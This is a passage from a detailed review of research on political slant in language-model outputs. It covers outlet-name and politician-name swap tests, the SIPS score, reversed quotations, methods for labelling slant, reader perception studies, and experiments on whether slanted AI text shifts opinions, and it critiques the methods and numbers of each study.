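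The systems' training could explain this. PEGASUS, BART and ProphetNet had learned to summarise from news published between 2007 and 2015, and Biden was vice president for most of that time. They still tended to call him vice president in summaries of articles from 2021, when he was president. They also wrote "administration" more often in Biden summaries, which Zhou and Tan interpret as a less individualistic picture of him. Neither pattern clearly favours a party, and Zhou and Tan reject the reading that the summaries are "anti-Trump".

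Swapping the names made some articles false. PreSumm copied a sentence in which Trump's wife and infant daughter had died in a car accident in 1972, which is true of Biden. PEGASUS produced the sentence "Vice President Joe Biden's Snapchat account has been suspended", when the suspended account was Trump's. The summaries changed most when the article was mainly about the politician, as in stories about Trump's impeachment, but a different name also makes the least sense in those articles.

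Zhou and Tan repeated the test with the Senate leaders Mitch McConnell and Chuck Schumer and found weaker differences. They suggest that the models were trained on less news about these two, but this test also used far fewer articles, which makes differences harder to detect.

*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) uses a newer design that replaces the names of politicians and parties in Spanish political posts with placeholders rather than false names, then attributes the same anonymised post to different party leaders. It tests how models acting as voters judge the posts, but a researcher could anonymise news articles for summarising in the same way. This would work poorly for a story about an impeachment, because the details identify the politician even without a name.

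### Nine outlet names and the SIPS score

Changing the outlet is simpler, because the article's facts stay the same. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, chose nine popular outlets using ratings from AllSides:

| Group | Outlets |
|---|---|
| Left | Associated Press, *The Guardian*, HuffPost |
| Centre | BBC News, *Forbes*, CNBC |
| Right | Fox News Digital, *Daily Mail*, Breitbart |

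Their main experiment tested labelling, not summarising. Six models labelled each article left (−1), centre (0) or right (1), first with no outlet named and then with each of the nine outlets. The articles came from two collections. One contained 4,500 articles with AllSides ratings, split equally between left, centre and right. The other contained 1,273 articles and was built for research on detecting extremely partisan news. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

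For outlet o and article a, the shift is

d(o, a) = label with the outlet named − label with no outlet named

The average shift for a group of outlets, S(g), is the mean of d over all articles and all outlets in group g. S(g) would be zero for all three groups if outlet names had no effect on the model's output, and negative for the left group and positive for the right if the output followed the outlets' reputations.

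Park and Kim combine the size and direction of the shifts in a score called SIPS, for source-induced prediction shift. It has two parts:

- Absolute sensitivity (AS) measures how far the labels move in either direction. For each article, it is the average size of the shift in each group, added over the three groups and divided by 6, the largest possible total.
- Agreement coherence (AC) is the share of the three groups that shift as expected: left for left-leaning outlets, right for right-leaning ones, and by no more than 0.3 for centrist ones.

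After averaging both parts over all the articles,

SIPS = √[(AS² + AC²) / 2]

Suppose a model labels the gun-bill article centre when no outlet is named, left for *The Guardian* and HuffPost, right for Fox and Breitbart, and centre for the other five outlets. The average shifts from the no-outlet label are −0.67 for the left group, 0 for the centre and 0.67 for the right. AS is (0.67 + 0 + 0.67) / 6, or 0.22. All three groups shift as expected, so AC is 1 and SIPS is √[(0.22² + 1²) / 2], or 0.72.

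If the model ignored the outlet completely, AS would be 0, but AC would be 0.33 because the centre group would still pass. SIPS would then be 0.24, so scores should be compared with 0.24 rather than zero.

| Model | AS | AC | SIPS | SIPS, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.439 | 0.605 | 0.529 | 0.465 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.479 | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.466 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.426 | 0.525 | 0.478 | 0.466 |
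| Phi-4 14B | 0.468 | 0.482 | 0.475 | 0.362 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.266 | 0.532 | 0.421 | 0.356 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.358 | 0.414 | 0.387 | 0.370 |

All six models scored well above 0.24, and their labels generally moved towards the outlet's known politics. The two parts of the score are more informative than the total. GPT-4.1 changed its labels least, but its changes usually matched the outlet's politics. Llama 3.3 changed its labels more, but those changes matched less often, and it got a lower SIPS score.

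AC also depends on how a model labels articles when no outlet is named. If the model already labels an article left-leaning, naming a left-leaning outlet can't move the label further left, so the left group fails and AC can't exceed 0.67. If a model labels too many articles centrist, its labels have more room to move in both directions, so this centre collapse could raise its SIPS score.

Naming the Associated Press as the outlet had little effect on the labels. Park and Kim suggest that the models had not yet learned its new AllSides rating, which moved from the centre to the left only in 2022. But raters also disagree about the agency, and Media Bias/Fact Check puts it in the centre.

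### Size, tuning and invented outlets

In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama families, SIPS scores rose almost in proportion to model size, but GPT-4.1 mini scored higher than the full GPT-4.1. Models tuned to follow instructions also scored higher than their base versions. Park and Kim conclude that such tuning amplifies the bias. The scores might also be higher simply because larger and instruction-tuned models contain more information about the outlets and make more use of everything in the prompt.

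The researchers tested whether models need to know an outlet for its name to shift their labels. They used GPT-4.1 to make up outlet names, such as "Progressive Voice" for the left and "Patriot's Chronicle" for the right. The table gives the average shift in the labels.

| Model | Invented left-leaning outlets | Invented right-leaning outlets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.238 | +0.297 | 0.535 |
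| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.041 | +0.356 | 0.397 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.043 | +0.352 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.045 | +0.199 | 0.244 |
| Phi-4 14B | −0.210 | −0.018 | 0.192 |

The gap is positive for every model, so a politically suggestive name was enough to shift the labels. Phi-4's labels moved slightly left even with the right-leaning names, so it helps to compare the two sides directly as well as comparing each with the labels given when no outlet was named. A second set of names, made from parts of real ones (such as "BreitWire"), produced larger gaps for every model except Llama.

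It can be reasonable to use an outlet's name: if an article gives few clues to its politics, knowing that it came from Breitbart is evidence of its slant. In the second collection, the outlet's name affected judgments of ordinary articles much more often than judgments of extremely partisan ones, which is consistent with the models relying on it when the text was ambiguous. But the prompt had told them to judge the article by its language, tone, framing and implicit messages, and an invented outlet has no record from which to infer a slant.

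The effect matters for any study that uses a model judge, because a judge that sees the outlet's name may partly be rating the outlet. Judges may also respond to other information about the source. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that were told a text came from a particular language model or a person of a particular nationality.

### Do outlet names change summaries?

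Park and Kim's evidence on summaries is much weaker. The five models other than GPT-4.1 summarised 450 articles with and without an outlet's name. One program found the people and organisations named in each summary, and another labelled the sentiment towards each as positive, negative or neutral. These labels measure something closer to stance than to slant.

Mistral's summaries changed the most. Naming an outlet changed the share of positive mentions by an average of 8.5 percentage points, negative ones by 15.9 and neutral ones by 18.2. These averages ignore direction, so they don't show whether a right-leaning outlet's name made the summaries more favorable to Republicans. The outlet's political leaning made almost no difference to the size of the changes. The share of negative mentions changed by 15.9 points for left-leaning and centrist outlets and by 15.8 for right-leaning ones.

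Random variation could produce changes of this size. If a summary names five people and the sentiment towards one changes from neutral to negative, both shares change by 20 points. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, which allows some randomness, and Park and Kim don't report how much summaries from the same prompt differed. Without that baseline, the figures are not evidence that outlet names affect summaries.

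The researchers also used a classifier to label the summaries' politics. Here 0 means left, 1 means centre and 2 means right.

| Model | Left-leaning outlet named | Centrist outlet named | Right-leaning outlet named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

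Only Gemma's summaries followed the expected order, from left to right as the named outlet went from left-leaning to centrist to right-leaning. For the other four models, naming a left-leaning outlet produced summaries further to the right than naming a centrist one. The published averages are all multiples of 1/90, so each probably comes from 90 summaries. In that case, Gemma's gap between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets amounts to six summaries moving by one step, which could easily be chance.

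In a small human test, five people labelled three summaries of each of ten articles, one for each group of outlets. A person's three labels were not all the same in 34 of 50 cases (68%). This is weak evidence that the outlet affects a summary's slant, because random guessing would produce differing labels 89% of the time, and the test did not include a comparison with three summaries written from the same prompt. In the one case that Park and Kim print in full, three of the five people labelled the summary with the right-leaning outlet's name as left-leaning.

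Individual examples are more suggestive. Gemma's summary of an article about a speech by Barack Obama included the words "cast Trump as a threat" when the named outlet was HuffPost, but omitted the point when the outlet was Breitbart. Llama once added a note that the article was not from Breitbart and seemed to come from a left-leaning source. So even an outlet swap can create a mismatch between the article and its named source that affects the model's output.

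Outlet names might also affect AI browsers, since the name normally appears on the page. That might be one reason Xia and colleagues found more attenuation in articles that went against their outlet's politics. Nobody seems to have tested this by putting the same article on copies of several outlets' pages, which would isolate the effect of the name.

### A prompt to reduce the effect

Park and Kim also tried to make the models ignore outlet names when labelling. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the labelling prompt repeatedly, showing it the scores of its earlier attempts on ten centrist articles. The rewriting stopped when SIPS fell below 0.3 or after ten rounds. For Qwen, this took seven rounds, and the prompt grew from 550 to 2,969 characters. The final version contained instructions to tag politically loaded words, give each a weighted score and choose "centre" unless one side clearly dominated.

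On the full collection, Qwen's SIPS fell from 0.529 to 0.279, but the two parts of the score don't support the researchers' conclusion that the model had become insensitive to outlet names. AC fell from 0.605 to 0.088, but AS fell only from 0.439 to 0.385, so the labels still moved almost as much as before, though no longer in the expected directions. An AC of 0.088 is also well below the 0.33 of a model that ignores the outlet, so even centrist outlets usually changed the label.

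The prompt had worked better on the ten articles used to develop it, where AS was 0.10 and AC was 0.40. All ten were centrist, compared with a third of the full collection.

GPT-4.1 improved more convincingly. Its AS fell from 0.266 to 0.094 and its AC from 0.532 to 0.364, both close to the values for a model that ignores the outlet. But a model that called every article centrist would match those values exactly, so a lower score is useful only if the labels remain accurate. The new prompts were for labelling, so their success doesn't show that a similar prompt would improve summaries.

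### Reversed quotations

A swap test changes who a text is about or where it comes from. A model can also make this kind of change itself when it attributes an opinion to someone who holds the opposite one. Yoo and Shin (2025), in *Fair or Framed?*, looked for such reversals in 10,850 news articles written by seven models. For each article, the model received ten short opinions from named people on a subject such as immigration, with between one and nine of the opinions left-leaning. GPT-4o then checked whether each person quoted in the article still held their original view.

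| Model | Quotations reversed | Share of reversals from right to left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.4% | 56.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 35.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34.4% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 34.0% | 66.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.7% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 33.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.2% | 51.8% |

DeepSeek's model changed right-leaning people to left-leaning ones twice as often as the reverse. For GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen model, the difference between the two directions could be due to chance.

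Some of the reversals may be paraphrases that the prompt permitted. The prompt described the model as a reporter "who does not strive for neutral coverage" and allowed it to "combine, reorder, or rewrite statements" to fit its position. Yoo and Shin attribute the reversals to the models' own politics and point out that the instructions forbade distorted quotations, but only exact quotations had to stay unchanged.

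The overall rate is also close to what random attribution would produce. If five of the ten people lean left and five lean right, a quotation attached to a random name will have the wrong politics half the time. The figure is 42% with a split of three to seven, 18% with one to nine, and 34% on average over the five splits in the study. The models may have mixed up the speakers, or the scoring may have paired names with the wrong opinions. Neither error would explain why DeepSeek's reversals went mostly one way. Checking whether each reversed quotation matched another person's opinion would help to distinguish mix-ups from rewritten opinions.

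Summarising gives a model much less freedom than the task Yoo and Shin set, in which models had to build a persuasive story from ten separate opinions. A model writing a default summary starts with a finished article that already gives each quotation a speaker and a context. The 33% to 38% range therefore can't be used to estimate how often summaries reverse someone's view. A summary of the gun-bill article would do so if it said that Hale welcomed the bill, an error that an ordinary accuracy check should catch.

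## Who decides what counts as slanted, and what readers take from it

Someone has to decide which texts lean left before anyone can count left-leaning summaries. In most of the studies described so far, the labels came from an organisation that rates news outlets, from trained coders or from a language model. A few researchers have asked ordinary readers instead.

### Outlet ratings applied to single articles

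AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check are American organisations that rate news outlets on a scale from left to right. Researchers can use these ratings to label thousands of articles without reading them, and the labels don't depend on a language model's political slant. But each rating describes an outlet's work as a whole, and an individual article can be quite unlike the rest.

Suppose the Associated Press sent its customers this short report on the gun bill:

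> The state senate voted 21 to 19 on Tuesday to require background checks on private gun sales. All Democrats supported the bill and all Republicans opposed it. Supporters said it would save lives, while opponents said it would burden law-abiding owners.

If *The Guardian* and Fox News both republished the report word for word, the three copies would get these labels from their outlets' ratings:

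| Publisher | AllSides | Media Bias/Fact Check |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Left | Centre |
| *The Guardian* | Left | Left |
| Fox News | Right | Right |

Only one of the six labels fits the text. These errors would also distort comparisons between articles and summaries. If a model summarised all three copies faithfully and a judge correctly called the summaries centrist, a study using AllSides ratings would record that two left-leaning articles and one right-leaning article had lost their slant.

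The 2026 television study by Dutta and colleagues scored more than 90% of Fox News episodes as leaning conservative, but only about 55% of MSNBC episodes and 30% of CNN episodes as leaning liberal. By that measure, labelling every CNN episode left-leaning would be wrong about 70% of the time. Ratings can also go out of date. On a scale from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), MSNBC's typical score fell from 46 in 2013–2016 to 34 in 2017–2020.

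Written news shows a similar pattern. In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, ten of the 15 outlets had a left or right rating, and those ten supplied at least 8,777 of the 13,777 articles. The model judge labeled only 5,396 articles from all the outlets as slanted, so it must have labeled at least 38% of the articles from left-rated and right-rated outlets as centrist. The audit avoided this mismatch between outlet ratings and article labels by scoring every article separately.

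These errors partly cancel out over large numbers of articles, which is probably why Rozado's count of partisan phrases matched AllSides ratings well when he compared whole outlets.

### Trained human coders

A trained coder reads the text itself and follows written instructions, so a neutral report gets the same label wherever it appears. In the television study, three research assistants scored 250 segments on an 11-point scale. The average weighted kappa between them, a measure of agreement that penalises small differences less than large ones, was 0.88.

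In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) used trained coders to label 500 texts that models had written about American and Chinese political issues. The labels ran from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. Agreement between the coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa, was 0.77 for the English texts and 0.76 for the Chinese ones.

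The television coders' higher agreement score may partly reflect the choice of segments. Dutta and colleagues sampled almost evenly from across the political range, so strongly partisan segments were much more common in the test than on television. Suppose two coders differ by one point on half of all texts and agree on the rest. If their ratings are spread evenly from −5 to 5, the usual weighted kappa is about 0.98. If the ratings are spread evenly over −1, 0 and 1, it falls to about 0.63, although the coders disagree just as often. Default news summaries are mostly near the centre, so coders would probably get lower agreement scores on them.

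Agreement among coders also can't reveal a bias they all share. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their assistants might have the same liberal bias that some researchers have found in GPT models. Recruiting coders from both parties and comparing their labels would help detect such a bias. The main limit on human coding is its cost. The 250 segments came from a collection of 3.5 million.

### Model judges

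A model judge can apply the same instructions to a whole collection. On the 250 television segments, GPT-4o agreed with the coders about as well as they agreed with one another, with a weighted kappa of 0.87. It did no worse on segments broadcast after its training data ended, so the agreement wasn't just due to memorisation of well-known programmes.

Dutta and colleagues repeated the test with four models from other companies. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite matched the coders about as closely as GPT-4o. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3.1 were somewhat less accurate: their scores explained about 75% of the variation in the coders' scores, compared with 83% for GPT-4o. On a larger sample of 10,000 episodes, the study's main findings held with all five models, including that Fox News is more conservative than MSNBC is liberal.

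Compared with GPT-4o, Grok gave more extreme scores on both sides, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled scores towards the centre, and Llama moved them slightly left. These differences matter when a study sorts scores into categories. In the television study, a score below 40 counts as liberal and one from 40 to 60 as neutral. If GPT-4o gave a segment 42 and Llama gave it 38, the scores would be only four points apart but fall into different categories. A study that counts categories could therefore report very different amounts of slant depending on which model scores the text.

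This happened on a large scale in an audit of Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four models rate 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government from 145 countries. The scale for each article ran from "strongly biased against" the politician to "strongly biased in favor", so the study measured stance rather than slant. The table shows how often each of the four models rated an article neutral.

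| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 19.5 |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 4.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.1% | 89.7% | 5.5 |

All four judges, including Grok, rated Wikipedia neutral more often than the other encyclopedia, but they disagreed widely about how much bias there was. Across both encyclopedias, Claude called 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%, so the two must have rated at least 61.9% of the articles differently. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was only 0.40 for the four judges. No people rated the articles, so the study can't establish whether Claude was too strict or DeepSeek too lenient.

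Vlahos and colleagues argue that because Grok criticised its own encyclopedia, Grokipedia, the difference lies in the articles rather than in the judges. This is good evidence against simple favouritism, but the judges could still share a preference. All four were probably trained on Wikipedia and may treat its style as the standard for neutral writing. Earlier studies also found that Grokipedia's articles were much longer, which gives a judge more chances to find a biased sentence.

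The audit also found that Grokipedia's ratings were 0.22 points more favourable, on a five-point scale, for each standard deviation that a politician's party stood further to the economic right. Wikipedia showed no such pattern, but was slightly more favourable to politicians from parties that support LGBT equality. Vlahos and colleagues pooled the four judges' ratings, so Claude, which gave far more non-neutral ratings than the others, may have influenced these results most. They also gave each politician the views of their party, which can misrepresent individual politicians, just as giving an article its outlet's rating can misrepresent the article.

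Model judges may also recognise one side better than the other. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left news content but only 2.0% of far-right content. This gap could help to explain the low scores for right-steered summaries in the test by Kennedy and colleagues, which used a single judge. The models also often labelled neutral articles left-leaning, and a judge that did the same would find a left-leaning slant in neutral summaries.

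One precaution is to test several judges before choosing one. Lim and Röttger tried six on their 500 human-labelled texts and picked Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had an average F1 score of 0.81 over the six labels. (F1 combines how often a judge is right when it applies a label with the share of that label's true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) Choosing a judge this way ensures that it resembles the coders, but it would also select for any bias the coders shared.

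### Readers of both parties

Readers can judge whether a text seems fair to them, which outlet ratings and trained coders do not directly measure. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest such study of language models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 evaluations, or 18 each.

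Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports for Stanford's business school that people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which were seen as closest to neutral. Republicans and Democrats both saw the second-strongest left-leaning slant in the models of Musk's company xAI.

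Readers' judgements depend on their own politics. Partisans often think balanced coverage is biased against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This effect could explain why Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but not easily why Democrats also saw the answers as left-leaning, since it should have led them to see a slant to the right. The agreement between the parties is therefore stronger evidence than either party's opinion alone.

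Perceived slant is different from inaccuracy or unfairness. The study concentrated on questions about values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. Readers saw an answer from one of Alibaba's models as left-leaning; it supported abolition and mentioned neither victims' families nor the possibility of deterrence. Hall warns that on questions of fact, the answer that seems neutral may not be the accurate one.

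Asking the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans. The neutral answers used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often. Readers trusted these answers more, but the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from those words and how much from giving both sides' arguments.

Omissions make summaries harder for readers to judge. Someone might rate the owners version of the gun-bill article as fair, then change the rating after reading in the article that police chiefs from six cities back the bill. A study of perceived slant could ask readers to rate a summary before and after seeing the source article. The difference would show how much slant readers miss when they see only the summary.

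Hall said in 2025 that "you can't use an AI to predict user perceptions accurately right now." This is consistent with GPT-4o's close match with trained coders on television news, because coders follow instructions that ordinary readers never see.

### Why answers to political questions don't measure summaries

The study by Westwood and his colleagues tested answers to questions, as did a *Washington Post* investigation in June 2026. The *Post* put political questions to six chatbots and sorted their answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these results:

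| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers. The percentages are consistent with a test of 30 questions, in which case Claude and Grok differed by one answer.

In Wulfsohn's *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (2026), Fox News reported the result as showing that ChatGPT had a left-leaning bias "80% of the time". The figure doesn't extend to news summaries, because a model has very different choices to make when it summarizes an article than when it answers a question. The wording could still suggest that the figure applies to everything ChatGPT writes.

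A model asked whether states should require background checks on private gun sales has to find the arguments itself and either take a side or decline to. In a summary of the gun-bill article, the arguments come from the article, and the model chooses which to keep and how to word them. A model that strongly supports background checks when asked for an opinion could still write the roll-call version, and one that always gives both sides could write the families version by following the article's order and emphasis.

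Results from Google's models suggest that slant in answers to questions can differ from slant in summaries. Gemini's answers were the most balanced in the *Post*'s test, but Huang and colleagues found that the largest Gemma 3 model, also from Google, produced far more right-leaning than left-leaning text when it summarised balanced sets of articles. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies tested different models and used different labelling methods. A proper test would give the same models questions and articles on the same subjects, then check whether the models with the most slanted answers also wrote the most slanted summaries.

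The *Post*'s categories have limits even for answers. The Decoder notes that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so leaving them out may not have been unfair. The language of a request can also change the result. In Lim and Röttger's study, the share of DeepSeek-V3's texts about Chinese issues that gave only favourable views rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese.

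### Do slanted summaries change opinions?

The most relevant experiment used summaries of historical events instead of news articles. Daniel Karell and colleagues had 1,912 people read about two events, either on Wikipedia or in summaries by GPT-4o. The summaries were factually accurate but framed the events differently. People who read GPT-4o's default summaries reported more liberal opinions than people who read Wikipedia.

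The researchers also told GPT-4o to give some summaries a liberal or conservative framing. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* reports that the liberal framing moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers towards more liberal opinions, while the conservative framing had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives. Accurate summaries can therefore influence opinions even when nobody has asked the model to take a side.

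The effect may be smaller for most political news. Karell told PsyPost, in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he had thought the summaries might well have no effect. He believes they did because the events were unfamiliar, and that people would probably not have changed their views about the attacks of 11 September 2001. By that reasoning, a summary should influence opinions about an obscure state bill more than opinions about a famous politician. The comparison with Wikipedia can't show how far either text was from neutral. If Wikipedia's articles on the two events leaned right, a balanced summary could have produced the same result.

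Search summaries may affect opinions without adding any information. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which some people saw an AI summary above a page of mock search results. The summary used only the headlines and extracts already on the page, and people spent about as long reading with it as without it, but it still influenced their attitudes. Because the experiment compared pages with and without a summary, the effect could come from repetition or prominence instead of slant.

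The evidence on biased chatbots is more detailed, but comes from a different setting. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 that was liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants didn't know the chatbot might be biased. They reported their opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve, before and after discussing them with the chatbot.

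Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved to the right compared with those who used the neutral one. Their odds of a more conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high on a topic that conservatives usually support, and about 4.2 times as high on one that liberals usually support. Among Republicans, the liberal chatbot roughly halved those odds on the conservative topic but had no clear effect on the liberal one, possibly because even the neutral chatbot had moved people to the left.

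In a second task, participants divided a city's budget between four services and then discussed it with the chatbot. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Recognising the bias didn't protect people from it, although those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

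These effects are a poor basis for predicting how much a news summary influences its readers. Fisher and colleagues told the chatbots which position to promote, and each participant exchanged at least three messages with them. In the budget task, 48% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion. A reader of a news summary usually gets one short text and hasn't asked for advice. The experiment measured opinions straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the changes lasted.

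Most evidence on flattened text is about trust. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) compared people's reactions to original news text and versions that a model had edited to reduce bias. Readers found the edited versions less biased against their own political group and trusted the edited headlines more. The effects were modest, and the models overestimated how well their edits would work. More trust could be good if the text is fair, but it could also make readers less likely to notice what a neutral-sounding summary leaves out.

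Flattening might also affect interest in politics. Xia and colleagues found that the browsers' summaries were clearer than the articles but less engaging. They measured this from the text and didn't test whether readers lost interest.

None of these experiments gave people differently slanted summaries of the same news article and then measured their opinions of the issue, so they provide no direct evidence that slanted news summaries change minds. A project at the University of California, Los Angeles, comes close to this design. It examines how models' summaries change news about Israel and Palestine and surveys people to see how those changes affect their perceptions of antisemitism and Islamophobia, but its published abstract gives no results.

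To test this directly, a researcher could randomly assign people to read the gun-bill article or one of its three summaries, then ask whether they support the bill. Comparing the families and owners versions would measure the effect of slant, and comparing the roll-call version with the full article would measure the effect of flattening. One short text is unlikely to change opinions much, so the researcher would need about 1,570 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two versions. Asking again a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.
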